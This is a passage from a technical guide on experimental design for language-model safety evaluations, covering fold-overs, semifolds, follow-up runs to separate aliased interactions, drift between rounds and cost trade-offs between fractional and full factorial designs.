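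Even when a design has words of odd length, they may be the wrong ones to remove. The better of the two 32-run designs for seven factors that Chen and colleagues compare has one four-letter word and two five-letter words. A full fold-over removes the five-letter words, which did little harm, and keeps the four-letter word. Reversing just the right factor removes the four-letter word instead and gives a design of resolution V. Li and Lin looked for the best second round for 77 designs with 16 or 32 runs, and for 52 of them it was better than a full fold-over. The best choice sometimes involves reversing several factors. Montgomery and Runger (1996), in *Foldovers of 2k-p resolution IV experimental designs*, point out that this can produce alias patterns that no single reversal can, and that widely used software may limit the options.

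The best first round also depends on whether there will be a second. Li and Lin describe a car company's experiment on crimp failures, which tested six factors in 16 runs at resolution IV. The team had money for another 16 runs, but all three words in the design had four letters, so a full fold-over would have repeated the same runs, and even the best alternative would have left one of those words. If the team had started with a resolution III design with words of three, three and six letters, a full fold-over would have left only the six-letter word. The 32 runs would then have had resolution VI, with every two-way interaction clear of the others. But if the money for the second round had disappeared, the team would have been left with a first round that was harder to interpret.

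### Half a fold-over

A fold-over doubles the number of configurations, but many of the added runs may be unnecessary. Chen and Jacroux (2015), in *On the Use of Semi-folding in Regular Blocked Two-level Factorial Designs*, report that Mee and Peralta (2000) found a fold-over of n runs usually lets the experimenter estimate fewer than n/2 additional two-way interactions. For most resolution IV designs, Mee and Peralta could estimate just as many by running only half of the fold-over, which is called semifolding. Chen and Jacroux found that semifolding becomes less effective as the number of factors grows.

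NIST gives a small example with four factors, eight runs and I = ABCD, which aliases the six two-way interactions in pairs such as AB and CD. The tester takes the four runs in which A is low, switches A to high, and adds only those four runs to the original eight. Across the 12 runs, AB and CD agree in eight and disagree in four, so their product averages 1/3. This is the same partial aliasing as in the 12-run Plackett-Burman design, so a regression that includes both interactions can separate them.

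There are 12 runs and 12 unknowns: a mean, a term for the round, four main effects and six interactions. The four extra runs separate the interactions, but the estimates are correlated and their standard errors are no smaller than those from the first eight runs. No runs are left over for estimating noise, but this matters less with language models because the tester can estimate sampling noise from the repeated responses at each configuration.

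The tester can choose which half of the fold-over to run. NIST suggests the half with the more desirable level of the reversed factor. For example, an operator who intends to keep the safety instruction could reverse that factor and add only the runs that include it.

A computer can sometimes choose a set of follow-up runs that is smaller than a semifold. *Chapter 8. Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a textbook on experimental design, gives an example with six factors in 16 runs, where the experimenter wants to separate one pair of interactions. A full fold-over adds 16 runs, a standard semifold adds eight, and a set that a computer chooses for that pair adds four.

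### Folding the 12-run Plackett-Burman design

The argument for a full fold-over doesn't rely on a defining relation, so it also applies to Plackett-Burman designs. Box and Hunter note that folding the 12-run design gives 24 runs, enough to study up to 12 factors without aliasing main effects with two-way interactions. A regular resolution IV design would need 32 runs for 12 factors. Folding raises the design's generalised resolution from 3.67 to 4.67.

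In the eleven-setting example, the interaction of persona and tools created false effects of 10 points for nine inert settings. In the reversed runs, all nine false effects change sign. The safety instruction, for instance, goes from -10 to +10. Averaging the two rounds leaves +30 for the persona, +30 for the tools and zero for the other nine settings.

The tester can then look for the interaction by averaging each run with its mirror image, which cancels main effects but not two-way interactions. Six of the 12 averages are 35% and the other six are 5%. The 35% averages come from exactly the pairs in which persona and tools match. The column for any other two-way interaction agrees with this pattern in between four and eight of the 12 pairs, so persona × tools is the only two-way interaction that fits by itself.

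This search doesn't require active parents, so it would also find the persona × tools interaction that the Hamada-Wu procedure missed when neither setting had a main effect. In that example, all eleven main effects are zero in the folded design, and the pair averages are the same as above.

The search still depends on few interactions being active, because the 12 averages provide only 11 comparisons for 55 possible interactions. If several are active, different combinations of them may fit the averages equally well.

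### When the model changes between rounds

Testers usually run a fold-over after seeing the first results, perhaps weeks later. By then the provider of a hosted model may have updated it. The judge model, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe, may also have changed, and so may the websites or services that the agent's tools use.

Box and Hunter point out that a 16-run fold-over has room for an eighth factor, high throughout the first round and low throughout the second. If the tester doesn't assign a setting to that column, R, it stands for the round itself. The product ACE is +1 in the first round and -1 in the second, so it equals R in every run. The effect of a change between rounds is therefore aliased with the ACE interaction.

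Suppose first that an update between the two rounds adds 5 points to the failure rate of every configuration. Each estimate compares runs within one round, so the main effects and the interaction chains stay the same. Only the difference between the two rounds' averages changes, and it is aliased with ACE and the other interactions whose words dropped out. In the web-fetching experiment, Granite's average call rate was 74.0% in one half and 84.2% in the other. The difference of -10.2 points is the three-way interaction. If the researchers had run the halves a month apart, the difference could equally have come from a change in the model or its tools.

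An update that changes the effect of a setting is worse. Multiplying R = ACE by E gives ER = AC, so a change in memory's effect is added to the chain AC + BG + DF. Suppose memory adds 12 points in the first round and an update then removes this effect. If no settings interact, the two estimates are +12 and 0, but the tester would conclude that memory adds 6 points and that some pair of settings in the chain has an interaction of 6 points.

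An update that makes the model safer overall can do this to several settings at once. Suppose it halves every failure rate in the second round of the memory example. The effects in that round halve too, so the estimate for memory is -6 instead of -12. Averaging this with the +12 from the first round gives memory a main effect of +3 points, when the true figure is zero. The estimates for the persona and the tools each fall from +12 to +6, which creates false interactions of 3 points in two other chains.

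Statisticians usually account for differences between rounds with a block term, an extra column in the regression that marks the round. Li and Lin recommend considering one because the two rounds normally happen at different times, and *Blocked semifoldovers of two-level orthogonal designs*, by Yang, Lin and Li, gives the same reason. The block term leaves the other estimates unchanged in a full fold-over, but it is essential in a semifold. In NIST's example, all four new runs have A high, so without a block term, a rise of 5 points between rounds would add 2.5 points to the estimate for A.

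A block term absorbs a uniform shift, but not a change in the effects of particular settings. To check for such a change, the tester can repeat some of the first round's configurations in the second, ideally including one that rarely failed and one that often did. A uniform shift would move runs 1 and 6 by the same number of points, whereas an update that halved the failure rates would take run 1 from 6% to 3% and run 6 from 30% to 15%. With 1,000 independent responses each time, the standard error of the change in run 6 would be about 2 points, so the tester would easily notice the drop. But two repeats can't show which setting's effect has changed. If they reveal a large change, the safest course is to rerun all of the first round on the new version.

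It is better to prevent the change where possible, by using fixed, dated versions of the model and judge and saved copies of whatever the tools read. A changed judge is the easiest problem to repair afterwards, because the tester can have the new judge regrade the stored first-round responses.

A tester who knows from the start that there will be 16 runs doesn't need two separate rounds. Box and Hunter suggest running each configuration next to its sign-reversed counterpart, with the order random both within and between pairs. The main effects then come from differences within pairs, which slow drift affects little because the two runs are close in time. The interaction chains come from comparisons between pairs, so drift adds more noise to them.

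## Choosing follow-up runs for a suspected interaction

After the fold-over, the tester knows that the seven-setting agent has a 12-point interaction, but not which pair of settings produces it. The candidates are persona × tools (AC), safety instruction × long conversation (BG) and retrieval × confirmation step (DF). The tester can rule out BG or DF alone by arithmetic, because either would imply a failure rate of -6% for some untested configurations. If the agent failed on 20% of requests with every setting off, instead of 6%, and the effects stayed the same, every predicted rate would be possible and the tester would need more runs.

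### A two-by-two test

The simplest follow-up varies only the persona and the tools and keeps the other five settings off. The table gives the failure rates each explanation predicts.

| Persona | Tools | If AC is responsible | If BG or DF is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 20% | 20% |
| on | off | 20% | 32% |
| off | on | 20% | 32% |
| on | on | 44% | 44% |

If AC is responsible, the tools add nothing without the persona and 24 points with it, so the interaction is ½(24 - 0) = +12. If BG or DF is responsible, the tools add 12 points either way and the interaction is zero. With 500 independent responses per configuration, the standard error is about 2 points, so the tester can easily distinguish an interaction of +12 from zero.

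The two configurations with only one of the settings on can distinguish the three explanations. The combination that looks dangerous cannot, because all three predict 44% there. The configuration with everything off repeats run 16 of the fold-over, so it also gives some warning if the model has changed since then.

The test measures the interaction only at the levels where the tester fixed the other settings. If b, d and so on are the codes of those levels, the result is

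AC + b·ABC + d·ACD + e·ACE + f·ACF + g·ACG + ...

where the dots stand for interactions of four or more factors. For the agent that fails on 40% of requests when persona, tools and retrieval are all on, AC and ACD are both +10 points. A two-by-two test with retrieval off gives 10 - 10 = 0, and one with retrieval on gives +20. The tester who left retrieval off would see no failures at all and would wrongly conclude that persona and tools are harmless together.

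An operator who cares about one particular agent can run the two-by-two with the other five settings fixed as they will be in production. For a more general answer, the tester can repeat the two-by-two with those five settings reversed. Averaging the two results cancels every three-way interaction in the formula, and a large difference between them shows that the other settings affect the interaction.

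Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, varied five training settings of a small language model in 16 runs with I = ABCDE, and measured prediction error after a few minutes of training. Large batches increased the error most. A separate interaction experiment then fixed the batch size at its low level, so it could not measure how batch size interacts with the other four settings. It ran all 16 combinations of those four, twice each at training times of 5 and 10 minutes, for 64 runs. The interaction of depth and width fell from +0.0101 at 5 minutes to +0.0049 at 10, but it rose from 44% to 59% of the main effect of depth, which shrank more.

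Chavarro Polania's conclusion that interactions were real but secondary holds for small batches, but the largest interactions may have involved batch size. At 5 minutes, depth raised the error by 0.0227 with small batches and by 0.0568 on average over both batch sizes in the screening design. The difference of 0.0341 estimates the interaction between depth and batch size, and is over three times the interaction between depth and width. This comparison is rough because the two experiments handled random seeds differently. The screening design could have estimated the interaction between depth and batch size directly, since it is aliased only with a three-way interaction, but Chavarro Polania used that design only for main effects.

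### Runs on which the explanations disagree

If the two-by-two test gives zero, the tester still has to distinguish BG from DF. In 1996, Meyer, Steinberg and Box published a method that considers all the explanations at once:

1. List the models that could explain the results so far.
2. Calculate each model's posterior probability, meaning its probability given those results.
3. Work out what each model predicts for each candidate run or set of runs.
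4. Choose the runs on which the predictions of probable models differ most.

Barrios Zamudio (2023), in *Using the BsMD Package for Bayesian Screening and Model Discrimination*, gives their criterion as

MD = Σ P(Mᵢ|Y) P(Mⱼ|Y) I(pᵢ, pⱼ)

summed over all i ≠ j. P(Mᵢ|Y) is the posterior probability of model i and pᵢ is the distribution of new results that it predicts. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how strongly the new results would favour model i over model j, on average, if model i were true.

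An older rule, which *GPdoemd* (2018) traces to Hunter and Reiner in 1965, is to run the configuration where the models' predictions differ most. Box and Hill objected in 1967 that this rule ignores noise and uncertainty about each model's parameters.

In the example, all three explanations fit the 16 results equally well, so their posterior probabilities depend only on the prior. If exactly one of the three interactions is active, the industrial rates from Li's thesis give probabilities of 90.5% for AC, 8.7% for BG and 0.9% for DF. The table shows the criterion applied to five candidate runs, assuming each model's predicted failure rate is exact.

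| Settings that are on | AC predicts | BG predicts | DF predicts | MD for 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | 20% | 8% | 20% | 10.0 |
| Persona | 20% | 32% | 32% | 6.6 |
| Persona, tools, long conversation | 44% | 32% | 44% | 4.9 |
| Retrieval | 20% | 20% | 8% | 1.1 |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The older rule ranks the first four runs equally, because the largest gap is 12 points in each. The MD criterion ranks the run with only a long conversation highest, because that run separates AC from its most probable alternative and because failure rates near 8% and 20% are less noisy than rates near 32% and 44%. If 20 of the first 100 responses in this run are failures, BG becomes about 1,270 times less likely relative to AC. The best next run is then the one with only retrieval on, which separates AC from DF.

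A tester who had to choose both runs in advance would do worse. The criterion would assign both to the long conversation, for a total of 20.0, because the prior makes DF so improbable that ruling it out hardly seems worth a run. That prior comes from factory experiments, and there is little evidence that it holds for language models. If the three explanations were equally probable, the retrieval run would score as highly as the long conversation, so it makes sense to try a few priors before paying for the runs.

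The last row scores zero because all three explanations predict the same result for every configuration in the fold-over. Consonni and Deldossi (2014), in *Objective Bayesian Model Discrimination in Follow-up Experimental Designs*, found a similar result in an injection-moulding experiment. Four factors remained after screening, and the experiment had covered only half of their 16 combinations. All the best sets of four follow-up runs came from the other half.

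Consonni and Deldossi also tested the method on a chemical reactor experiment for which the results of all 32 combinations of five factors were available. They started with only eight of these runs, which formed a resolution III design. In the original method, a model is a set of active factors together with their interactions up to a chosen order, so five factors give 32 models. After eight runs, the most probable model had no active factors, and every factor's probability of being active was below 50%. They then used the criterion to choose four more runs from the 52,360 possible sets. With all 12 results, the model with factors B, D and E had a probability of 0.73 under the original priors and 0.86 under their own. Both versions led to the same most probable model although they shared only one of their four follow-up runs, so the exact choice of runs did not matter much here.

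Barrios Zamudio repeated the reactor example with one follow-up run at a time, updating the probabilities after each. Three of the four runs were among those the criterion chose when it selected all four together. B, D and possibly E already stood out after the third, so a tester working this way might have saved a run.

These probabilities assume that one of the listed models is true. As *GPdoemd* notes, the Box-Hill approach ranks models against each other and in effect keeps the least inaccurate one. If the real cause is a three-way interaction that the tester never listed, one of the wrong models can still get a probability near 1. The tester can guard against this with little effort by checking that the top-ranked model predicts the actual failure rates well, not just better than the other models do.

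### Runs that make every suspect estimable

The 12 points might also be split between two pairs of settings, in which case it is better to estimate all three interactions than to ask which one is responsible. Wu describes the usual textbook approach, which statisticians call optimal augmentation. The experimenter names the aliased interactions of interest, and an optimal-design algorithm adds enough runs to make them estimable. The algorithm works with the matrix X whose columns are the terms to estimate. After the fold-over, the AC, BG and DF columns are identical, so X'X has no inverse and least squares has no unique solution. The added runs have to make those columns differ. A common choice is the set of runs that maximises the determinant of X'X, which makes the estimates jointly as precise as possible.

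In the example, three extra runs are enough, even with a block term δ for a shift in the failure rate since the fold-over. The fold-over already gives the mean, the main effects and the sum AC + BG + DF = 12. If no other interactions are active, the expected failure rates are:

- with only the persona on: 32 - AC + δ
- with only a long conversation: 20 - BG + δ
- with only retrieval on: 20 - DF + δ

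If all three rates are 20%, then AC = 12 + δ and BG = DF = δ. Since the three interactions sum to 12, δ must be zero, and AC accounts for the full 12. If the rates are 24%, 16% and 20%, the same calculation gives AC = 8 and BG = 4.

A tester using model discrimination with the three single-interaction models would get that second case wrong. The observed 16% for the long conversation is closer to the 20% predicted by the AC model than to the 8% predicted by the BG model, so the tester would rule out BG even though it is responsible for a third of the total. A tester who thought of the possibility beforehand could add a model that splits the effect between AC and BG.

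Augmentation doesn't need prior probabilities, and it treats all the named interactions as worth estimating. It therefore takes many runs when the list is long, whereas model discrimination can use a few runs to test the most probable rivals. *Design of follow up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation* compares the two aims in three numerical experiments, finds that the best runs depend heavily on the criterion used, and proposes a criterion that combines them. For a safety evaluation with a short chain like this one, augmentation seems the better default because it needs only three configurations and doesn't depend on a prior from castings and chemical processes.

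### Conditional main effects

Sometimes no further runs are possible, for example because the provider has retired the model. Wu argues that a tester can still learn something from the old results by describing them with conditional main effects. These are the simple effects from the phishing example, such as the effect of the persona when tools are present. They follow from the main effect and the interaction:

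CME(A|C+) = ME(A) + INT(A,C)

CME(A|C-) = ME(A) - INT(A,C)

Su and Wu turned this into a method in 2017. When a main effect and an interaction involving the same factor have similar sizes and the same sign, they replace both with the single conditional effect A|C+. When the signs are opposite, they use A|C-. In the example, the persona's main effect and the interaction chain are both +12. If the chain's effect comes from AC, the persona adds 24 points with tools and nothing without them, so one conditional effect replaces two ordinary ones. If it comes from BG, the safety instruction adds 8 points in long conversations and removes 16 in short ones. If it comes from DF, the conditional effects are +12 and -12. Neither BG nor DF gives a simpler description, so the method points to AC, which is the correct interaction.

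But the 16 results can't confirm it. The column for A|C+ is ½(a + ac), which equals ½(a + bg) in every run of the fold-over, so a persona effect plus a BG interaction would have produced the same failure rates. According to Wu, the method can de-alias effects without new runs because conditional effects are not all orthogonal to each other and so can be alternative explanations of the data. But the tester's reason for preferring one explanation is then an assumption about mechanisms, that a setting often works at only one level of another. This assumption is plausible for an agent that needs a tool before a bad instruction can do damage, but wrong when failures happen because two settings don't match.

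One of Wu's examples shows how uncertain the choice can be. In a filtration experiment with I = ABCD, the traditional analysis found that A, C, D, AD and DB were significant. The conditional analysis reduced these five effects to three, A|D+, D|B- and C, with a similar fit and smaller p-values. But DB is aliased with AC, and strong heredity would have favoured AC, because A and C both had significant main effects, while D did and B did not. Peng (2018), in *Discussion*, a response to Wu's paper, also counts fewer effects and smaller p-values among the method's advantages. Neither is strong evidence that DB is the right interaction, because the analyst chose the conditional effects after seeing which ones fit well. It is safest to use the method to decide which two-by-two test to run first.

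### Choosing each run from the results so far

The methods above start from existing results, but a tester could instead choose every run adaptively from the beginning. Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, trained a neural network on simulated experiments to do this. After each result the network chooses the next configuration, and a Bayesian analysis at the end estimates which effects are active.

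They compared the method with a fixed design optimised for the same budget and statistical model. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method finds most of the active effects and raises few false alarms.

| Task | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding interactions, 6 factors in 14 runs (F1) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Finding main effects, 26 factors in 16 runs (F1) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
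| False discoveries among main effects, same task | 30% | 38% |
| Finding main effects, 15 factors in 16 runs (F1) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Finding interactions, 8 factors in 24 runs (F1) | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The last two rows show no real difference. With 15 factors, the adaptive method had no advantage at 10 or more runs. For interactions, it had no advantage at any budget with four or eight factors, and with six factors its lead disappeared by 24 runs. With 15 factors and only four runs, an older method that discards unpromising factors in batches did better (0.29) than both the adaptive network (0.16) and the fixed design (0.03).

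Lejeune Herman and colleagues explain why using early results to choose later runs brings limited gains. In a linear model with constant noise, once the active effects are known, the precision of their estimates depends on which runs the tester chose, not on the results. Early results can therefore help only to identify the active effects, and a fixed design with enough runs does that just as well. Failure rates don't quite fit this account because their noise depends on the rate itself, so a tester could also use early results to find where responses are most informative.

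The simulations and the final analysis also assumed strong heredity, so the method can't find an interaction unless both of its parent main effects are active. In one check on data that followed only weak heredity, the network's score for main effects did not fall. That check is weak evidence about interactions, because the method almost never found them in that task even under strong heredity. The method's 95% intervals for active interactions contained the true value only about 75% of the time, so a tester would still want to run a separate two-by-two test of any interaction it found.

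### Fresh prompts and a test fixed in advance

A tester who picks the largest interaction from a set of results needs new responses to confirm it, because retesting it on the same responses will give the same answer. The fold-over gives seven interaction chains. If no settings interact, the probability that at least one chain passes a 5% significance test is 1 - 0.95^7, or about 30%. On new responses, a false interaction has only a 5% chance of passing. A real interaction will usually look smaller than it did at first, because chance helped make it the largest.

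A follow-up run needs new prompts, because new responses to the same prompts can't show whether the interaction holds more widely. Suppose the tester used 50 prompts with 20 responses each, and the failure rate rose by 24 points when persona and tools were combined. The whole rise might come from 12 prompts that always fail with both settings on, while the other 38 are unaffected. More responses to these 50 prompts would reproduce the 24 points almost exactly. But in a new sample of 50 prompts, the share affected could easily be quite different, since its standard error is about 6 points however many responses the tester collects for each prompt.

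Random seeds cause the same problem in Chavarro Polania's study. In the interaction experiment, which reran every configuration with a fixed seed, the setting that controls how long the learning rate declines had an apparent effect of -0.0028 at 10 minutes (95% interval -0.0041 to -0.0015). In the 16-run design with five seeds per configuration, the estimate was -0.0013 (95% interval -0.0052 to +0.0026). The two experiments also differ in batch size, but Chavarro Polania warns that the fixed-seed intervals probably understate the variability. For the five-seed runs, Chavarro Polania chose five effects in advance to test together and corrected for testing all of them, and only the effect of the learning rate setting failed the corrected test.

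Before collecting any responses from the agent, the tester could write down a plan to test four configurations of persona and tools, with the other settings as in production. The plan would specify 500 new prompts for each configuration, one response per prompt, and the same judge model and scoring rule throughout. It should also state the decision rule. For example, the tester might accept the interaction if its 95% interval lies entirely above 3 points, reject it if the interval lies entirely below 3 points, and otherwise collect a preset number of further responses. With a true interaction of 12 points and a standard error of about 2, the interval would typically run from about 8 to 16.

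The Bayesian analysis in the reactor example could legitimately combine old and new results because its 32 models covered every possible set of active factors, so the choice of models didn't depend on the first eight runs. If a tester instead adds a model because of an odd pattern in the first round, the first-round responses count twice, once in suggesting the model and again in supporting it. The tester should therefore judge that model on the new responses alone.

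## When a fraction is worth its aliases

Follow-up runs repair a design that left out most of the configurations, but in many language model evaluations the tester had little reason to leave them out. A fraction saves money only if an extra configuration adds a cost beyond that of the responses sampled there, and a program can add or remove a line of a system prompt almost for free.

### Set-up cost and sampling cost

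*Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* treats the choice of design as a problem of managing resources, and counts the cost of setting up each experimental condition separately from the cost of each subject. In a language model evaluation, the conditions are configurations and the subjects are responses. If a configuration costs c to set up and a response costs r to sample and judge, M configurations and N responses cost

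cM + rN

The standard error of a main effect depends on the total number of responses, N, but not on the number of configurations, M, as long as the configurations share the responses equally and the responses are about equally variable. With 6,400 responses and a failure rate near 10%, the standard error is √(4 × 0.09/6,400) = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. The table applies this to seven settings, at 5 cents per response.

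| Configurations | Responses at each | Standard error (points) | What the design merges | Cost if set-up is free | Cost at $50 per set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 0.75 | main effects with two-way interactions | $320 | $720 |
| 16 | 400 | 0.75 | two-way interactions with each other | $320 | $1,120 |
| 64 | 100 | 0.75 | only interactions of three or more factors with other effects | $320 | $3,520 |
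| 128 | 50 | 0.75 | nothing | $320 | $6,720 |

If set-up is free, the eight-run design costs as much as the full one and is no more precise, and the effect it attributes to memory can come from the interaction between the persona and the tools. If set-up costs $50 per configuration, the full design costs about nine times as much, and a fraction starts to make sense. The savings are better spent on new configurations than on more responses at the same eight. Spending the full design's $6,720 on those eight would buy 126,400 responses and cut the standard error to 0.17 points, but each estimate would still combine 16 effects. Adding eight configurations would cost only $400 and would separate every main effect from the two-way interactions.

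A tester can cover all 128 configurations with the same 6,400 responses and use 800 test prompts instead of 50. The configurations divide into 16 fractions of eight runs each. The tester assigns 50 prompts at random to each fraction and runs every prompt in all eight configurations of its fraction. Differences in difficulty between prompts cancel within each fraction, and the aliases cancel across the 16 fractions.

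A few heavily sampled configurations are better for showing that particular agents rarely fail. If a configuration shows no failures in 800 responses, the upper limit for its failure rate is about 0.4%, compared with 6% after 50 responses without a failure. An operator who wants to know how one change affects one agent needs only two configurations. With 3,200 responses at each, the standard error of that simple effect is also 0.75 points.

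### When configurations are expensive

A setting can take substantial work to set up if it needs a fine-tuned model, a new retrieval index or a hand-built environment. The total work depends on how much of it the tester can reuse across configurations. If one of the seven settings is the choice between an old and a new retrieval index, two indexes serve all 128 configurations. If three settings change the training data, the tester needs eight fine-tuned models to cover every combination. It would then be sensible to train only four of them, using the half with I = ABC, and to cross those four with all 16 combinations of the four settings that are easy to change. The aliasing then comes only from the part of the design where the fraction saves training runs. Four models may still be too few, because collecting more responses won't average out random differences between training runs.

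If people grade every response, their time depends on the total number of responses and gives no reason to prefer a fraction. A fraction does save time if someone has to read transcripts from each configuration to check that the tools work. At ten minutes per configuration, eight take 80 minutes and 128 take more than 21 hours. Skipping the check is risky because a configuration that always crashes can look perfectly safe.

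### Does a fraction gain precision?

Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, worked out the variance of a fraction's estimates when the only randomness is which unit (in an evaluation, a test prompt) receives which combination. If every effect is the same for every prompt, estimates from a fraction and from the full design have equal variance, even though the fraction puts more responses at each configuration.

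A later paper, *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, drops that condition. An eight-run fraction of seven settings has 16 times as many prompts per configuration as the full design, but its estimate also gives each configuration 16 times the weight. Each configuration therefore contributes 16²/16 = 16 times as much variance, but the fraction has a sixteenth as many configurations, so the two changes cancel. The fraction still has a gain, on average over all the fractions the tester could have chosen, equal to the variation of the aliased effects from prompt to prompt.

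The usual variance formula does not reflect this gain. In one scenario of a simulation with 400 units and three factors, the fractions had half the true variance of the full design, but the estimated variances were about the same, so the confidence intervals were no narrower. The gain also applies only to conclusions about the prompts in the experiment. If a tester treats them as a sample from a wider population, sampling the prompts adds the same variation back.

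The full design has another advantage, which is that the tester can check the assumption behind the fraction. Each fraction inside the full design gives its own estimate of a main effect. If the aliased effects are zero, these estimates differ only by noise. The test statistic is

T = Σ (estimate from fraction j - weighted average)² / (variance of estimate j)

and the tester compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than there are fractions. In the web-fetching experiment, the two halves gave topic effects of -23.5 and -2.4 points for Granite. Treating the 147 requests behind each rate as independent samples, T is about 28, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A tester who had run only one half could not have calculated it.

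If the aliased effects are zero, the tester can also combine the fractions' estimates by giving more weight to the less variable ones. This cut the variance from 4.65 to 2.83 in a scenario where one half was much more variable than the other. Weighting will seldom help with failure rates, however. When each setting raises or lowers the failure rate by a fixed amount, p(1-p) has the same average in every fraction of resolution III or higher, so the weights are equal. The weights differ only if some interactions are active, and then it is hard to defend the assumption that the aliased ones are zero. The tester also should not use the test to choose between the two estimates, because it can miss small aliased effects that still bias the weighted one.

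### A new configuration for every response

Twenty settings give over a million combinations, too many to test in full even if each takes no effort to set up. The tester can instead draw a new configuration at random for every response, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their 12 factors.

Choosing one fraction at random does not remove the error from aliasing. In the seven-setting example where persona and tools interact by 8 points and memory has no effect, half of the 16 possible fractions estimate memory's effect as +8 points and the other half as -8. The estimate is unbiased because these values average to zero, but it is wrong by 8 points whichever fraction the tester draws.

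When the settings are drawn at random for each response, the memory column and the persona × tools column are no longer identical. Their correlation is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√N. For 6,400 responses the standard deviation is 0.0125, so an 8-point interaction typically shifts the memory estimate by 0.1 points. If all 190 two-way interactions among twenty settings were 2 points each, together they would typically shift it by about 0.3 points, less than the sampling error. Unlike exact aliasing, this error shrinks as the tester collects more responses, and adding interactions to the regression removes the error they cause.

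Random sampling also covers combinations well. Any three of the twenty settings are on together in about 800 of the 6,400 responses, and any five in about 200, so a failure that needs several conditions at once has a good chance of showing up.

Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, studied this kind of design for biology, where each cell in a dish receives a random set of genetic changes. They proved that, for any k, if no interaction involves more than k factors, switching each factor on with probability one half is very nearly optimal for estimating all effects of up to k factors. In their simulations, one half still appeared best when there were larger interactions.

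Their guarantee about sample size is much looser. Under this guarantee, a number of observations proportional to K³ ln K is enough, where K is the number of terms in the model. Twenty settings with all their two-way interactions give 211 terms, which makes K³ ln K about 50 million. This is an upper bound, and far fewer observations can be enough. The proof also assumes that all observations are equally noisy, which is only approximately true of failure rates.

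Shyamal and colleagues also compared random sampling with a 64-run resolution V fraction of eight factors, taking 64 observations with each. The mean squared error was 0.14 for the fraction and 0.16 for random sampling. The simulated factors didn't interact, so aliasing couldn't increase the fraction's error. Random imbalance raises the error by roughly the number of terms divided by the number of observations, which is 14% here but about 3% for 211 terms and 6,400 responses.

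These benefits depend on having many different configurations. If the tester draws 16 at random and samples 400 responses at each, the correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25, however many responses the tester samples. With twenty settings, 16 configurations are also too few to separate the main effects, and statisticians call such a design supersaturated. Woods and Lewis report that these designs have been controversial, but that recent evidence supports them when few factors matter and their effects are large.

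The main practical drawback of using a new configuration for every response is that nobody can inspect every configuration. If one combination of settings silently breaks the agent, the tester may see only a few scattered odd responses.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Some settings depend on others. An agent can't have permission to send mail without approval if it has no mail tool, so a quarter of all combinations are impossible. In the eight-run design, each of the four combinations of any two settings appears in two runs, so the tester would lose two runs. The remaining six are too few to estimate a mean and seven main effects.

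The main effect of the permission is not defined here, because it averages over agents with and without the tool. Pashley and Bind make the general point that a factorial effect depends on the outcomes of unobserved combinations, so those outcomes have to be meaningful. A better design replaces the two settings with one that has three levels: no mail tool, a tool that needs approval, and a tool that doesn't. With five other two-level settings, this gives 96 configurations instead of 128. The difference between the last two levels is the effect of the permission on an agent that can use the tool.

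A combination can also be possible but unavailable, for example because a platform's policy forbids it. Suppose that in the web-fetching experiment the researchers had no result for requests with the original topic (A) and operation (B) but no modifier (C). Pashley and Bind describe three ways to estimate a main effect from what is left. For the topic's effect on Granite, which is -12.9 points with all eight results, they give:

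| Results used | What the estimate contains | Estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The half with I = ABC | A + BC | -23.5 |
| The four results where B and C match | A + ABC | -23.2 |
| All but the missing one and its counterpart with a neutral topic | A + (-AB + AC + ABC)/3 | -15.4 |

Pashley and Bind list the two-way interactions in the last row as AC and BC, but the comparison they describe gives AB and AC. They expect the second method to beat the first because three-way interactions are usually smaller. On Granite, the choice between the two methods made almost no difference, and the partial aliasing in the last row did the least harm.

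If the tester fits a regression with every interaction and some factor combinations are missing, the software drops terms. Pashley and Bind warn that the usual output doesn't make the resulting aliases obvious.

### Prompts with exactly three components

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) consider a stricter rule that every run must have the same number of factors switched on. They tested 15 prompt components, such as a worked example or an instruction to think step by step, with exactly three in each prompt, because models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. They measured Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, not its safety.

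The usual two-level designs switch each factor on in half of the runs, which would put seven or eight components in the average prompt. Under the three-component rule, adding one component means removing another, so the results show only how components compare with each other. A component with a coefficient of zero is about as good as the average component, so it may still do harm.

In place of the usual balance, Xie and colleagues try to use each component, and each pair of components, equally often. They chose 21 of the 455 possible three-component prompts. These have 63 places for 15 components, so if the components are spread evenly, each appears only four or five times. The prompts also contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs never appear, and the results can't show whether those pairs interact.

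The balancing made the estimates more evenly precise. In the three versions that Xie and colleagues tuned with a pilot study, the largest standard error was 1.16 to 1.37 times the smallest, compared with 2.87 times for a random set of 21 prompts. It is less clear that balancing led to better prompts. On new problems, the three components that the random set ranked highest raised accuracy by 1.1 points over a prompt with no components, and the three it ranked lowest reduced accuracy by 6.7 points. The best tuned version produced a gain of 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

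The experiment used 200 problems for each of the 21 prompts, or 4,200 answers. A program can assemble these prompts automatically, so the same number of answers could have covered all 455 prompts about nine times each. Every component would then have appeared in 91 prompts and every pair in 13, giving exact balance without a search for a design. Using the same 200 problems for every prompt kept differences in difficulty out of the comparisons, but rotating problems through balanced groups of prompts could have kept much of that benefit. The main experiment could also have included the prompt with no components, to show whether a component helps at all.

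### Choosing a design

In the table below, set-up is cheap if preparing all the configurations in the design would cost little compared with sampling the responses.

| Set-up cost | Number of settings | Interactions expected | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | up to about 10 | any | All combinations, with few responses at each |
| Cheap | more than about 10 | any | A new random configuration for every response |
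| Cheap for some settings only | any | any | A fraction of the expensive settings, crossed with all combinations of the cheap ones or random draws from them |
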